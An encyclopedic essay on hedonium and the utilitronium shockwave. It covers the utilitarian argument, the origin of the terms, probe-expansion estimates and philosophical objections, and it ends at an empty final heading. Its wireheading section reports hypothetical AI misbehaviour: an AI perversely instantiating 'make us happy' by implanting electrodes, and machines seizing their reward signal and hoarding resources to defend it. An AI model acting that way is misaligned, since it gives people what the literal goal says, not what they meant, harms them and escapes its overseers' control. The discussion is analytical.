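# Hedonium and the utilitronium shockwave: converting the universe into pleasure

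## The argument for converting the universe into bliss

Hedonium is a hypothetical kind of matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. The utilitronium shockwave is the hypothetical process of converting all reachable matter into such a substance, using self-replicating probes that spread through space at close to the speed of light. Both ideas developed online from about 2010 among rationalists, transhumanists and effective altruists (people who use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good). Some of them think the conversion would be the best thing that could ever happen, while others take it as proof that the moral theory behind it is flawed.

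That theory is hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, whoever or whatever feels it. It combines ethical hedonism with impartiality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* defines ethical hedonism as the claim that only pleasure has value and only pain has disvalue. "Pleasure" here includes contentment, relief and tranquillity as well as ecstasy. On this view, friendship, knowledge and achievement matter only through the pleasure they contain or cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *History of Utilitarianism* describes impartiality as the commitment to treating everyone's interests as equally important.

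Jeremy Bentham wrote the first systematic treatise of utilitarianism, and the British philosopher David Pearce remarks in *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* that its original audience was legislators, not biologists or computer scientists. Legislators can change people's circumstances but not their nervous systems. Someone who can also design minds has a much wider choice, and the utilitarian rule of maximizing happiness then favors converting the universe into bliss, an option Bentham's readers had no reason to consider.

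### The steps

1. Only pleasure is good in itself, and only pain is bad in itself.
2. Pleasures and pains add up, so the total of pleasure minus pain ranks one outcome against another.
3. It makes no difference who feels them, or where, or when.
4. Minds can be designed, and many materials could run them, so matter that now feels nothing could be made to feel pleasure.
5. The best use of any piece of matter is therefore whatever arrangement yields the most net pleasure from it.
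6. The best possible future is therefore one in which all reachable matter has that arrangement.

The argument reduces to a product:

total value = resources reached × net pleasure per unit of resources

One can measure the resources in kilograms, joules or computational operations. The shockwave is a plan to use as many of them as physics allows, and hedonium is whatever produces the most pleasure per unit. An uninhabited star produces no pleasure. A planet of moderately happy people produces some, but presumably far less than the maximum, since most of its mass is rock and most of what its brains do has little to do with pleasure. People usually picture the result as uniform because, if one arrangement gives the most pleasure per kilogram, putting any matter into another arrangement would reduce the total.

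Critics reject different steps of the argument. Pluralists about well-being reject step 1. Theron Pummer (2017) points out that most of them agree that pleasure is good for people but think other things are too. According to the wiki of the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety, no homogeneous arrangement of matter is optimal for complex values. A pluralist would therefore want a varied universe. Preference utilitarians, who think that what matters is satisfying desires, also reject step 1.

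Step 2 needs a single scale for all pleasures and pains. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Ole Martin Moen finds conflicting intuitions about whether one exists. He proposes that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of one dimension along which experiences vary, which would give hedonists roughly the scale they need to add them together. Negative utilitarians still object, because they put relieving suffering ahead of creating pleasure and deny that a large amount of pleasure can make up for suffering.

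Egoists reject step 3, as do people who discount the future merely because it is distant. People with "person-affecting" views also reject it, because they hold that we have obligations mainly to those who exist or will exist anyway. On this view, leaving a galaxy unconverted wrongs nobody. Critics of step 4 may share all of the hedonist's values, but they doubt that engineered matter, or a computer, would feel anything.

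The formula treats its two factors as independent, which complicates steps 5 and 6. In *The potatium shockwave*, the economist Philip Trammell (2019) supposes that better experiences take disproportionately more resources to produce. In that case, a probe that uses its resources to perfect one planet forgoes others it could have made moderately pleasant, and the largest total may come from a vast number of mediocre experiences. Over a finite period, the result moves back towards hedonium, because spreading further brings diminishing returns. Trammell's point changes only what follows from the hedonist's values.

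All six steps rank outcomes. The argument needs a further premise, which utilitarians accept, that we have a duty to bring about the best one. Pearce concludes that because a strict utilitarian cannot discount the future, the technical feasibility of a shockwave would by itself seem to make working for it mandatory, even if it is centuries or millennia away.

Part of this argument does not depend on hedonism. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) argued that an enormous amount of potential value is lost every year that stars shine on empty space. He assumed only that welfare adds up across people and that it matters equally whenever it occurs. He noted that his conclusion still holds for people who also value noble character, relationships and beauty. A person can therefore reject hedonium at step 1 and still want to send the probes.

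### Where the words come from

On LessWrong (2010), a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence, a user called PeerInfinity created a wiki page for "utilitronium" on 7 June 2010. A note on the page said that the concept was hard to find through a search engine but had come up in some comments on the site. The page also linked to "Utilitronium shockwave". Both terms were therefore in use before that date, earlier than most of the essays about them, and who first used them is unknown. "Utilitronium" was modelled on "computronium", matter arranged to perform the most computation per unit of resources. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, rewrote the entry on 14 July to define utilitronium as relatively homogeneous matter optimised for maximum utility. For an imagined AI whose only goal was paperclips, utilitronium would be paperclips.

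"Orgasmium" had a narrower meaning. In a discussion on the LessWrong wiki, a contributor objected to a redirect from orgasmium to utilitronium, arguing that utilitronium serves the values of whoever makes it and need not be sentient, whereas orgasmium has to experience something. Nesov accepted the distinction in a reply dated 19 January 2011, but added that what orgasmium experiences should be called bliss or happiness, since nobody necessarily experiences utility. The two substances are the same only for a hedonist.

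Pearce discussed the shockwave in Facebook posts from 2012 and 2013, collected in *Social Media Pre-2014*. The phrase had been on the LessWrong wiki for about two years by then, so it did not originate in his posts, but he did a lot to spell out what the shockwave would demand of a utilitarian.

The origin of the word "hedonium" is clearer. The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum's *Hedonium* entry credits it to Carl Shulman's essay *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (24 March 2012), which compares how much energy the two feelings require. Shulman also coined "dolorium" for the opposite substance, which Knutsson quotes him as defining by maximum pain per unit of resources. "Orgasmium" had described a state of mind, whereas Shulman's two terms describe efficiencies, so they can serve as the second factor in the formula, with dolorium as its most negative value. Bostrom used "hedonium"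 in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which spread the word well beyond the blogs.

### How far the conversion could spread

Von Neumann probes, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, would do the spreading. These machines would build copies of themselves from the materials they find. The most detailed plan for them is in Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013), which is about why no alien civilisation has reached Earth, not about pleasure. To sharpen that puzzle, the paper calculates how few resources humans would need to settle other galaxies.

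Their plan begins with the planet Mercury. Automated mines take it apart and turn about half of its mass into solar collectors around the Sun. Each new collector powers more mining, so the mining speeds up and the whole planet is gone in about 31 years. The collectors then power fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns, which fire probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator of perhaps 30 grams and a rocket for slowing down on arrival. The replicator then builds more collectors and sends a second generation of probes to the stars of its new galaxy.

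The braking rocket limits the speed, and the speed limits the reach. Armstrong and Sandberg considered three designs.

| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Launch mass | Probes per galaxy | Greatest distance (light years) | Galaxies reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 2 | 4.0 billion | 116 million |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 2 | 7.6 billion | 762 million |
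| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 40 | 13.3 billion | 4.13 billion |

The fastest probes need forty copies per target because, at that speed, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram can destroy one. The fusion version uses the most energy, about six hours of the Sun's output with realistic losses, which gives the paper its title. If the replicator weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the launches would need the Sun's output over roughly 750 to 11,400 years, still a very short time on a cosmic scale. These calculations concern what known physics permits, and nobody can build an antimatter rocket or a 30-gram replicator today. But the conclusion does not depend on any one part, because most of the parts have substitutes.

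Under the plan, each probe flies directly to its target galaxy, and a more distant target only means a longer flight between launch and braking. The conversion would therefore begin at billions of separate points rather than spread from star to star in a continuous front, as the word "shockwave" suggests.

The expansion of space limits which galaxies any spacecraft can reach, however fast it travels. Because the expansion is accelerating, even light that leaves today will never reach galaxies beyond a certain distance. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) calls this boundary the event horizon and notes that most galaxies in the famous Hubble Deep Field images have already crossed it. We see them by light that left long ago. Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the boundary at 16.5 billion light years and calls the region inside it the "affectable universe". This region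 holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those now observable.

Two differences explain most of the gap between Ord's 20 billion and the 4.13 billion in the table. Armstrong and Sandberg counted only bright galaxies, and they assumed probes that coast and gradually slow as the universe expands, while Ord's boundary is for light. Each difference accounts for a factor of about two. Because volume grows as the cube of distance, a civilisation that can sustain only a tenth of the speed of light would, by Ord's calculation, reach a thousandth of the matter.

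Delay matters surprisingly little, because the roughly three galaxies that move out of reach every year make up only one part in five billion of the reachable volume. Losing 1% would take 50 million years, and a billion-year delay would lose about 20%. After some 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, the cluster to which the Milky Way belongs, would remain within reach. These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Ord says the analysis would have to be redone if the expansion turned out not to accelerate.

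### What the numbers come to

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom estimates that the matter and energy within reach could support at least 10^85 computational operations, equivalent to 10^58 human lives run as computer emulations, according to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter. The EA Forum wiki also gives his more cautious estimate of about 10^35 biological human beings living around 10^18 to 10^20 stars.

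The larger number, 10^58 lives from 10^85 operations, implies 10^27 operations per life. A century has about 3.2 × 10^9 seconds, so a life of a hundred years runs at about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. That roughly agrees with the 10^17 or less that Bostrom gave for a human brain in 2003. The larger number counts lives but doesn't measure how pleasant they are.

Hedonium would increase the other factor, pleasure per operation. Suppose, for illustration, that some substrate produced a thousand times as much net pleasure per operation as an emulated human enjoying a good life. The same 10^85 operations would then yield as much pleasure as 10^61 good human lives. For a hedonistic utilitarian, filling the universe with happy people instead would forgo 99.9% of the achievable value. Nobody has measured such a ratio, and the true figure could be far higher, or could be one.

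The same factor outweighs almost every effect considered in the discussion of rockets. Launching at half the speed of light instead of 99% reduces the number of galaxies reached by a factor of about 36. Waiting ten billion years puts about 80% of the galaxies out of reach, but a civilisation that waited that long and then made hedonium would still produce some 200 times as much pleasure as one that left at once and made happy people. Ord suggests that waiting even longer could matter far more. Erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures, so a civilisation that waited 500 billion years for space to cool might get a trillion times as much computation from the same energy. He treats that as an upper bound, since hardware may not work in such cold, and other researchers have questioned the strategy.

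### A cause area?

Most writers on the shockwave stop short of fully endorsing it. *Encouraging a hedonium shockwave as a long term cause area*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, openly advocates it. (A "cause area" is a field of problems that deserves money and careers.) The post calls the shockwave the best possible outcome for intelligent life to bring about, and denies that the proposal is a reductio ad absurdum of utilitarianism. It argues that even slightly raising the probability of a shockwave outweighs nearly any other cause. It also asks readers how to make people take the goal seriously, and proposes leaving inhabited solar systems alone to ease people's fears.

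The commenters were polite but mostly unpersuaded. One would rather turn a lot of matter into art, culture and diverse conscious beings, and was willing to trade but not to give up 99.9999% of the universe. Another thought that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, were already on course to create the shockwave if and only if it proved to be right, and that waiting to find out would lose little.

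The most practical reply was that even somebody who wants hedonium should work on its prerequisites, such as human survival and better spaceflight, rather than on hedonium itself, because research on it has no clear advantage centuries or millennia before anyone could make hedonium. Bostrom had similarly concluded in 2003 that, for utilitarians in general, cutting the risk of extinction or a comparable permanent failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years.

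That advice is good on speed but less decisive on values, because survivors might not want hedonium. Under the same illustrative factor of a thousand, a universe of happy people counts as 1 and a universe of hedonium as 1,000. If humanity has an even chance of surviving, and survivors would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing hedonium, then raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds about 0.02 to the expected total. Raising the chance of that choice to two in a thousand adds about 0.5, twenty-five times as much. A believer in the shockwave therefore has some reason to care about persuasion as well as survival, provided that anything written now could still influence a decision so far away, which the post gives no evidence for.

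## What hedonium would be, and whether it would feel anything

A civilisation that chose hedonium would still have to decide what to build. LessWrong describes it as a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness, in a constant state of supreme bliss, but doesn't explain how to make it. Definitions based on efficiency are more useful to an engineer. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) measures pleasure per kilogram and second, whereas Shulman measured it per joule or per computation. These measures could favour different substances, since hot, fast hardware may produce more pleasure per kilogram and second but less per joule than cold, slow hardware. A hedonist with billions of years to use a limited supply of energy would probably care more about pleasure per joule.

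### Bostrom's shortcuts

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an AI with hedonism as its final goal. It makes computronium and uses it to run digital minds in a state of euphoria. For efficiency, it omits every mental faculty not needed for pleasure and takes every computational shortcut that doesn't spoil the pleasure. The AI judges this by its own definition of pleasure, so a mistake in that definition would affect every mind it runs, and the AI would have no reason to notice.

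The scheme assumes that a computer can feel something. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) asked experts how likely it is that computer systems capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. The median answer was 90%, the mean 86.4% and the most common answer 100%. Respondents saw no obvious barrier to such systems, but some theories require a biological substrate, and Pearce, among others, doubts that digital computers can be conscious. A high probability for digital minds in general also does not carry over to hedonium, which would lack most of what makes up a mind.

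Bostrom's AI might simulate only the reward circuitry and leave out memory, sensory perception, executive function (planning and self-control) and language. This would save the computing power needed to run the rest of the brain. Whether it would also lose some kinds of pleasure depends on what pleasure is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI agents built on language models could have lives that go well or badly, distinguishes sensory pleasure (pleasant experiences) from propositional pleasure, such as being pleased that the store is open. A mind without memory or language has no concept of a store, so it can't be pleased that one is open.

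It is harder to tell whether sensory pleasure would survive. On the "distinctive feeling" theory, all pleasant experiences share one feeling. If so, reward circuitry might produce that feeling by itself. Another theory treats pleasure as a tone that experiences have, much as sounds have a volume. Just as there is no volume without a sound, a mind that perceives, remembers and thinks nothing may have no experience for the tone to belong to. Attitudinal theories hold that a pleasure is an experience towards which somebody has a favorable attitude. Pleasure would then require both an experience and a mind capable of the attitude, and it is unclear whether either would remain.

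The AI might also simulate its minds coarsely, treating a neuron or a group of neurons as one unit and skipping the processes inside. Each level of detail it skips reduces the computation needed, but the feeling may depend on one of those levels. A coarse copy of a happy person could behave exactly like the original without feeling anything, so no test of behavior would reveal the loss. If hedonium had no language, it also could not report whether it felt anything.

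The AI could also save work with a lookup table, computing a result once, storing it, and reading it back whenever the same inputs recur. This method suits hedonium unusually well because a mind in an unchanging state constantly repeats the same computation. In the extreme case, the AI would compute a single moment of bliss and from then on only look up the stored result. Nothing would be lost if feeling requires only the right outputs for the right inputs, but if feeling comes from the computing itself, the AI would no longer be producing pleasure, only storing a description of it.

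Finally, many minds might share most of their underlying machinery. Suppose a thousand minds each need 100 units of resources to run, and 99 of those units go to machinery they all have in common. Running the common part once reduces the total from 100,000 units to 1,099, or about 1.1% of the original. But the more the minds share, the weaker the case for counting them as a thousand separate minds.

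### Whether identical copies count

Hedonium presumably consists of one optimal state repeated an enormous number of times. If the repetitions don't count separately, nearly all of the total value disappears, however many galaxies the probes reach.

In *Quantity of Experience* (2006), Bostrom argued that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one. He also considered intermediate cases, such as a computer gradually sliced in two, and suggested that the number of identical experiences need not be a whole number. *Replication Ethics* (2017) describes an opposing intuition, "replication futility". Suppose someone runs an emulation of a woman, Alice, living her life, and then runs it again. According to this intuition, the second run adds nothing to the value of the universe and nothing for Alice, even though each emulation has the sense of enjoying its life.

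Some people who hold that view may accept that the second Alice has her own experiences and deny only that they add value, which is an ethical claim. The strongest version is a claim about minds, that all the runs together amount to a single set of experiences. *Replication Ethics* notes that this fits some accounts of consciousness. If only the functional pattern of information processing matters, no fact about the physical hardware should affect the experience, including how many times the pattern occurs.

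This is awkward for believers in hedonium, because many of them rely on the same premise to claim that silicon could feel as well as neurons do. They can answer that the pattern determines what an experience is like and the number of physical runs determines how many experiences there are, just as two performances of a symphony are separate events with the same score. The single-experience view also has a problem if the universe is infinite and every possible experience already occurs somewhere, because it then implies that nobody can ever add a pleasure or prevent a pain.

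Even if exact copies counted only once, a designer could easily vary them. With 193 features of experience that each come in two variants, there are more than 10^58 combinations, enough to make each of Bostrom's 10^58 emulated lives unique. But *The saturation view: some responses* outlines the "Saturation view", on which near-duplicates also add less and less value, up to a limit. This view concerns the value of repeated pleasure and doesn't change the number of experiences.

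### The largest sum, not the greatest intensity

Hedonistic utilitarianism doesn't require every part of the hedonium to be in ecstasy, although the phrase "supreme bliss" suggests it would be. In a reply to Shulman, Simon Knutsson (2017) points out that a hedonist would design the hardware to produce the largest sum of pleasure, at whatever intensity achieves it. Ten experiences of intensity 1 are worth as much as one of intensity 10. He leaves open whether the largest sum would come from a few intense experiences or many mild ones.

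Trammell supposes that better experiences take disproportionately more resources to produce. If so, a given amount of resources would yield the most pleasure by producing many mild experiences. He calls the result "potatium", presumably after "muzak and potatoes", the philosopher Derek Parfit's phrase for a life barely worth living.

For example, using invented numbers, suppose a civilisation has 100 units of resources. Running an inhabited site at intensity x takes 4 + x² units, including 4 for reaching and equipping the site. The civilisation can therefore run 100/(4 + x²) sites, and the total pleasure is 100x/(4 + x²).

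| Intensity per site | Cost per site | Number of sites | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| 10 | 104 | 0.96 | 9.6 |

Total pleasure peaks where 4 + x² − 2x² = 0, so the best intensity is 2, the square root of each site's fixed resource requirement. A civilisation that chose intensity 10 would produce over 60% less pleasure than it could have. If the fixed requirement were 100 instead of 4, the best intensity would be 10. The best intensity is therefore lower when new sites require few resources, and replicators weighing 30 grams would make expansion require very few.

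The answer changes if the resources needed per site don't rise at an increasing rate as pleasure intensifies. If a site needs 4 + x units of resources at intensity x, total pleasure is about 33 at intensity 2 and about 71 at intensity 10, and it keeps growing as the pleasures get stronger. Nobody knows how the resources needed for engineered pleasure would rise with its intensity, so Trammell's argument shows only that hedonium could be mediocre.

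The same example illustrates Trammell's exception for finite time horizons. Suppose the civilisation can reach only five sites before its time runs out. At intensity 2, they would use 40 of the budget of 100 and yield a total of 10. Using the whole budget raises each site to intensity 4 and the total to 20. The limit on how far probes can travel should have a similar effect, because once a civilisation has settled every galaxy it can reach, it can use its remaining resources only to improve the places it already has.

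### Are pleasure and pain equally cheap?

Anyone who can build hedonium can presumably also build dolorium, its pain-producing counterpart. Shulman used H for the hedons per joule that the best pleasure-producing hardware would yield, and D for the dolors per joule that the best pain-producing hardware would yield. By default, he expected H to equal D "by symmetry".

A hedonist has good reason to care whether he is right. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of filling the universe with hedonium and a 10% chance of filling it with dolorium by mistake. If the same resources can produce as much pain as pleasure (H = D), the project's expected value is 80% of the value of a universe filled with hedonium. If they could produce ten times as much pain as pleasure, the expected value would be slightly negative, and the hedonist should call the project off.

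Human experience seems to count against the symmetry, since the worst pains look stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman attributes this to evolution. The pain of a deadly injury may exceed the pleasure of an orgasm because death reduces an animal's reproductive success far more than a single sex act increases it. An engineer would not have to copy that imbalance, and Shulman sees no problem with the idea of pleasures much more intense than ours. He adds that the symmetry does seem to hold, judging by data such as agents' choices and the number of "neuron-equivalents" involved.

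The evolutionary argument removes one reason to expect an imbalance between pleasure and pain, without showing that the two should be equal. Magnus Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, asks what justifies the words "by symmetry". On some Epicurean views, the complete absence of pain is the limit of pleasure. If so, an engineer could not create a positive counterpart to pain, because no state would be more pleasant than being perfectly untroubled.

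Knutsson makes a more basic complaint, that nobody has explained what a hedon or a dolor is. He compares the problem to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. If a unit of fear is a "fearon" and a unit of pride is a "pridon", we can't say whether one could produce as many fearons per joule as pridons without knowing what counts as one of each. He does not insist that the analogy is exact. Someone who accepts Moen's view that pleasure and pain lie on a single dimension, on opposite sides of a common zero, can answer part of the complaint, because fear and pride are not related in that way. But comparing outputs per joule still requires a unit on that dimension.

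One candidate unit in the academic literature is the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change in pleasure or pain that a subject can detect. Researchers could perhaps ask people to report such steps in moderate pains. Steps would be harder to identify in fish, and it is unclear what a future machine would have to do to produce one. Knutsson also worries that a machine could score far higher than any human on this measure by running through a huge number of barely distinguishable steps, without suffering especially badly.

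Another way to set the unit is to call a pleasure and a pain equal when an agent would be only just willing to accept the pain to get the pleasure. Knutsson asks how the choices of existing humans and animals could support a claim about optimal hardware. This method could also build a moral view into the measurement. If a negative utilitarian and a traditional utilitarian each set the unit by the trades they think right, they will disagree about how much pain there is, when their real disagreement is about how much it matters.

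He has a related objection to Shulman's proposal to distinguish traditional hedonists from those who give pain more weight by the trades they would make between hedonium and dolorium. Two people who weigh pain the same way might still make different trades because they disagree about the engineering.

H and D are rates, like miles per hour, so even a proof that H = D would not rule out pains far more intense than any pleasure. The equation also leaves out the work of developing the hardware and software, and dolorium might be easier to make than hedonium.

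### Armstrong's semantic problem

Even if someone defined the hedon, an engineer would still need a way to tell whether a given program produces any. Armstrong (2015), in *Hedonium's semantic problem*, starts with a very crude candidate, a program that repeats "I have ultimate happiness!" forever and has a variable called "My_happiness" that either keeps rising or stays at its maximum. Nothing in the program makes these labels accurate. If the labels alone were enough, a universe full of such programs would go from perfect joy to perfect misery when English speakers swapped the meanings of "happiness" and "suffering", even though nothing in the machines had changed.

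The argument borrows from the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that following rules for manipulating symbols is not the same as understanding them. Armstrong agrees that meaning can't come from symbol manipulation alone, but he thinks Searle draws the line in the wrong place. He compares four processes that all carry out the same thinking:

1. Napoleon commands his troops at Waterloo.
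2. A robot takes Napoleon's place there and thinks and acts as he did.
3. A simulated Napoleon commands simulated troops in a virtual Waterloo.
4. A "Boltzmann brain", a brain that forms by chance out of random particles, happens to go through Napoleon's thoughts for a day.

Searle would distinguish the first Napoleon from the second, because he regards organic minds as special. Armstrong distinguishes the third from the fourth. The first three have symbols that correspond to things around them, real or virtual, so they can make predictions and check whether they were right. The fourth has thoughts about cavalry but no cavalry around it, and we call it Napoleon only because we have heard of the real one.

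Armstrong proposes to test for meaning by checking whether a system predicts its surroundings reasonably well, whether the relations among its symbols allow only one sensible interpretation, and whether its concepts behave correctly in ways the programmers did not write in. A system that passes can't be small. For example, a program's bliss might involve building on the memory of its happiest moment. If someone relabelled "memory" as "spatula", an outside analyst should still have to conclude that "spatula" meant memory. The program must therefore form, retrieve and use many memories every time it runs. A pointer to a memory module stored elsewhere would not be enough, because anyone could change the program's meaning by changing the module.

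"I expect to become happier" causes more trouble. An expectation can turn out wrong, and its owner then revises it. If identical copies of the program run over and over, each expectation is either right every time or wrong every time, and Armstrong thinks it is then no longer an expectation. A sense of being someone who could explore the world would also be meaningless in a universe packed with copies of oneself. These requirements conflict with Bostrom's shortcuts, which would remove memory and perception and replace repeated computation with stored results.

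One commenter replied that Armstrong had conflated what makes a symbol meaningful with what makes a state feel good, which may have little to do with each other. Researchers studying the second question have proposed their own requirements. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, for instance, holds that a conscious representation must be available to the whole system, seem to be happening now, and belong to an experienced world. Such requirements might make hedonium bulkier than its admirers imagine, but that would only limit how densely pleasure could fill the universe. The commenter also saw no obvious reason why hedonium would need even human-level complexity, since an animal could probably be just as happy.

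Armstrong answered that the minimum should be above the human level, because a happy state needs both a mind and an environment rich enough for the mind's symbols to refer to something. He thought that one happy moment copied across the universe would not count as happy. When another commenter suggested filling the universe with human brains under constant stimulation, Armstrong asked in what sense they would still be human if they never used their memories. He also asked whether brains that could be lobotomised without changing anything were already lobotomised.

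Armstrong's case is strongest for propositional pleasure, because nobody can be pleased about a victory without some idea of what a victory is. It is weaker for sensory pleasure, since a newborn baby seems to feel pain long before it has a concept of pain that could pass his tests. Swapping the word meanings shows that the word "happiness" contributes nothing to the program, but it leaves open whether another small program, with no words in it, might feel good. Armstrong presented the post as an argument and admitted that nobody knows how much of a mind happiness requires.

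He would probably not object to a universe full of varied agents that explored, interacted and made choices, and were as happy as possible. But he doubted that "hedonium" was the right word for them, since extreme happiness would be only one of their features.

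## Cosmic wireheading as an objection to hedonistic utilitarianism

Wireheading means producing reward or pleasure directly, by stimulating the brain or seizing the reward signal, without the events that normally cause it. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Artificial Superintelligence* (2015), traces the word to experiments in the 1950s, when James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in rats' brains and let the animals press a lever to give themselves small shocks. The rats kept pressing, and Olds and others announced that they had found the brain's "pleasure centers". Neuroscientists have since questioned this. According to The Next Web (2021), the current may have made the rats want more of it without making them like it. A hedonist would see nothing good in craving without enjoyment, because it isn't pleasure. Hedonium would be wireheading that did produce pleasure, on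 the largest possible scale.

### From electrodes to loops

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines programmers who give a very capable AI a simple, kindly goal. In John Danaher's summary for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the AI is first told to make people smile, and it paralyses their faces into smiles. If the programmers forbid it to touch the facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. Told to "make us happy", it implants electrodes in people's pleasure centers and keeps them in a permanent "bliss loop". A digital version takes fewer resources. The AI copies people's minds into computers, gives the copies the equivalent of a drug, and replays a short recording of the resulting ecstasy forever. If the copies count as "us", this produces far more happiness than electrodes in living brains could.

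Bostrom calls such outcomes "perverse instantiation". *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, explains that the AI would know what its programmers had meant but would pursue the goal they wrote. A better goal would be hard to write. Bostrom points out that no programming language has a basic term for happiness, so any definition must end in mathematical operators and memory addresses.

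The programmers would regard the loop as a catastrophe, but a hedonistic utilitarian would have fewer objections, since the AI departs from the theory mainly by caring only about "us". Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, remove that restriction. They imagine a genie that will enforce whatever moral theory someone gives it, exactly and forever. If given hedonistic utilitarianism, it would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience possible.

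Wireheading has another meaning in AI research. A machine built to maximize a reward signal might take control of the signal and set it to the highest value, instead of doing the work that was supposed to earn the reward. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013), Yampolskiy called this an unsolved problem for self-improving machines above a certain level of ability. Such a machine need not feel anything, because the reward may be only a number in its memory.

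A machine with its reward at the maximum might still use up all the matter within reach. *Superintelligence 12* gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has made them, it can always use more resources to become slightly surer that there are ten. The machine with maximum reward could likewise keep building defenses to protect its reward. To an outside observer, the result might look just like hedonium, though a hedonist would think it worthless if nobody in it felt any pleasure.

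### The refutation

The objection to hedonistic utilitarianism concerns only the case in which the pleasure is real. It has two premises:

1. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, no possible universe is better than one full of hedonium.
2. Some possible universe is better than one full of hedonium.
3. Therefore, hedonistic utilitarianism is false.

The argument is valid, so a hedonist has to reject a premise. Most of the dispute is about the claim that a better universe is possible. The main evidence for this claim is that people react negatively when they imagine hedonium. Muehlhauser and Helm infer from this reaction that pleasure is not the only thing we value.

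Philosophers had tested hedonism with similar examples long before anyone wrote about hedonium. Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974) would give its user any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Pummer's *Lopsided Lives* uses Roger Crisp's improved version, which compares two lives that feel exactly the same. One contains real friends and real knowledge, and the other is a simulation. Hedonism ranks them equally, but most people think the first life goes better. In Nozick's version, people may refuse to plug in simply because they prefer what they already have. Comparing two whole lives avoids this problem.

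In Crisp's other well-known example, a soul can choose between the life of the composer Haydn and the life of an oyster, which has only faint pleasure but can last as long as the soul likes. If pleasures add up, a long enough oyster life contains more pleasure than Haydn's. Hedonium raises the same problem, except that the total grows with the number of minds instead of the length of one life.

*Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* describes a case closer to the shockwave, in which a machine gives people maximal pleasure for an abnormally long life while they fly through deep space at near light speed so that nobody can ever interfere. Most people say they would refuse the machine, but according to the essay, people can be wrong about their own desires when they answer such questions. The question also concerns what someone would choose for themselves. A person might turn down the machine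 and still think that a universe full of such passengers would be better than an empty one.

### Yudkowsky's three essays

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and the founder of LessWrong, gives reasons for the reaction. *Not For the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007) begins with a conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who predicted pills that would simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real science couldn't compete. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible and said he would make sure never to take them.

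He accepts that people usually do what makes them happy, but he denies that happiness must therefore be their only reason. If he takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, less pain is one result, but it may not be the most important one. It is much harder to show that happiness is the only result that matters. He would also place no value on a screensaver that produced beautiful pictures in a closed room where nobody ever saw them. He concludes that full value requires both a real discovery and somebody who enjoys it, and hedonium would have only the enjoyment.

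A hedonist can answer that we care about real discoveries because they cure diseases and lead to further pleasures, while the pill would do neither. That may explain where the preference came from. But Yudkowsky says he would stay out of a simulated world even if another pill could make him forget it was simulated, so he, at least, seems to value reality for its own sake.

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* (2009) argues that we value novelty for its own sake, though boredom may have evolved to make us explore. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, and a scientist shouldn't get bored with learning from evidence. Between these extremes, Yudkowsky thinks, people want a steady supply of things that teach them something new. Playing the same level of a video game forever would be boring even if the pixels changed shade each time. An efficient machine that didn't value novelty would explore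 only until further searching was no longer worthwhile, then keep repeating the best method it had found. Aliens without this value might turn themselves into orgasmium.

Some readers doubted that this was a general human value. One commenter distinguished people who can happily play *Mario Kart* thousands of times from those who always need the new *Final Fantasy*, and asked why the second group should get to use so much more energy on fun. Another saw no reason not to collapse into orgasmium once we had met our other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere.

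In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that leaving out a single human value could make the whole future worthless. A mind without boredom might replay one optimized experience forever. A mind that cared about feelings but not about what they refer to would feel that it had found the perfect lover or helped a friend without having done either. One that cared about everything except experience might make discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy.

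This is a much stronger claim than is needed to refute hedonistic utilitarianism. Someone can think hedonium far better than an empty universe and still reject hedonistic utilitarianism because they think a varied civilisation would be better still. Yudkowsky also says that the standard by which he judges the future exists only in human brains. A hedonist who believes in moral facts independent of anyone's preferences can therefore reply that Yudkowsky has described what humans want, and that humans may want the wrong thing.

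### Happy lives without the lives

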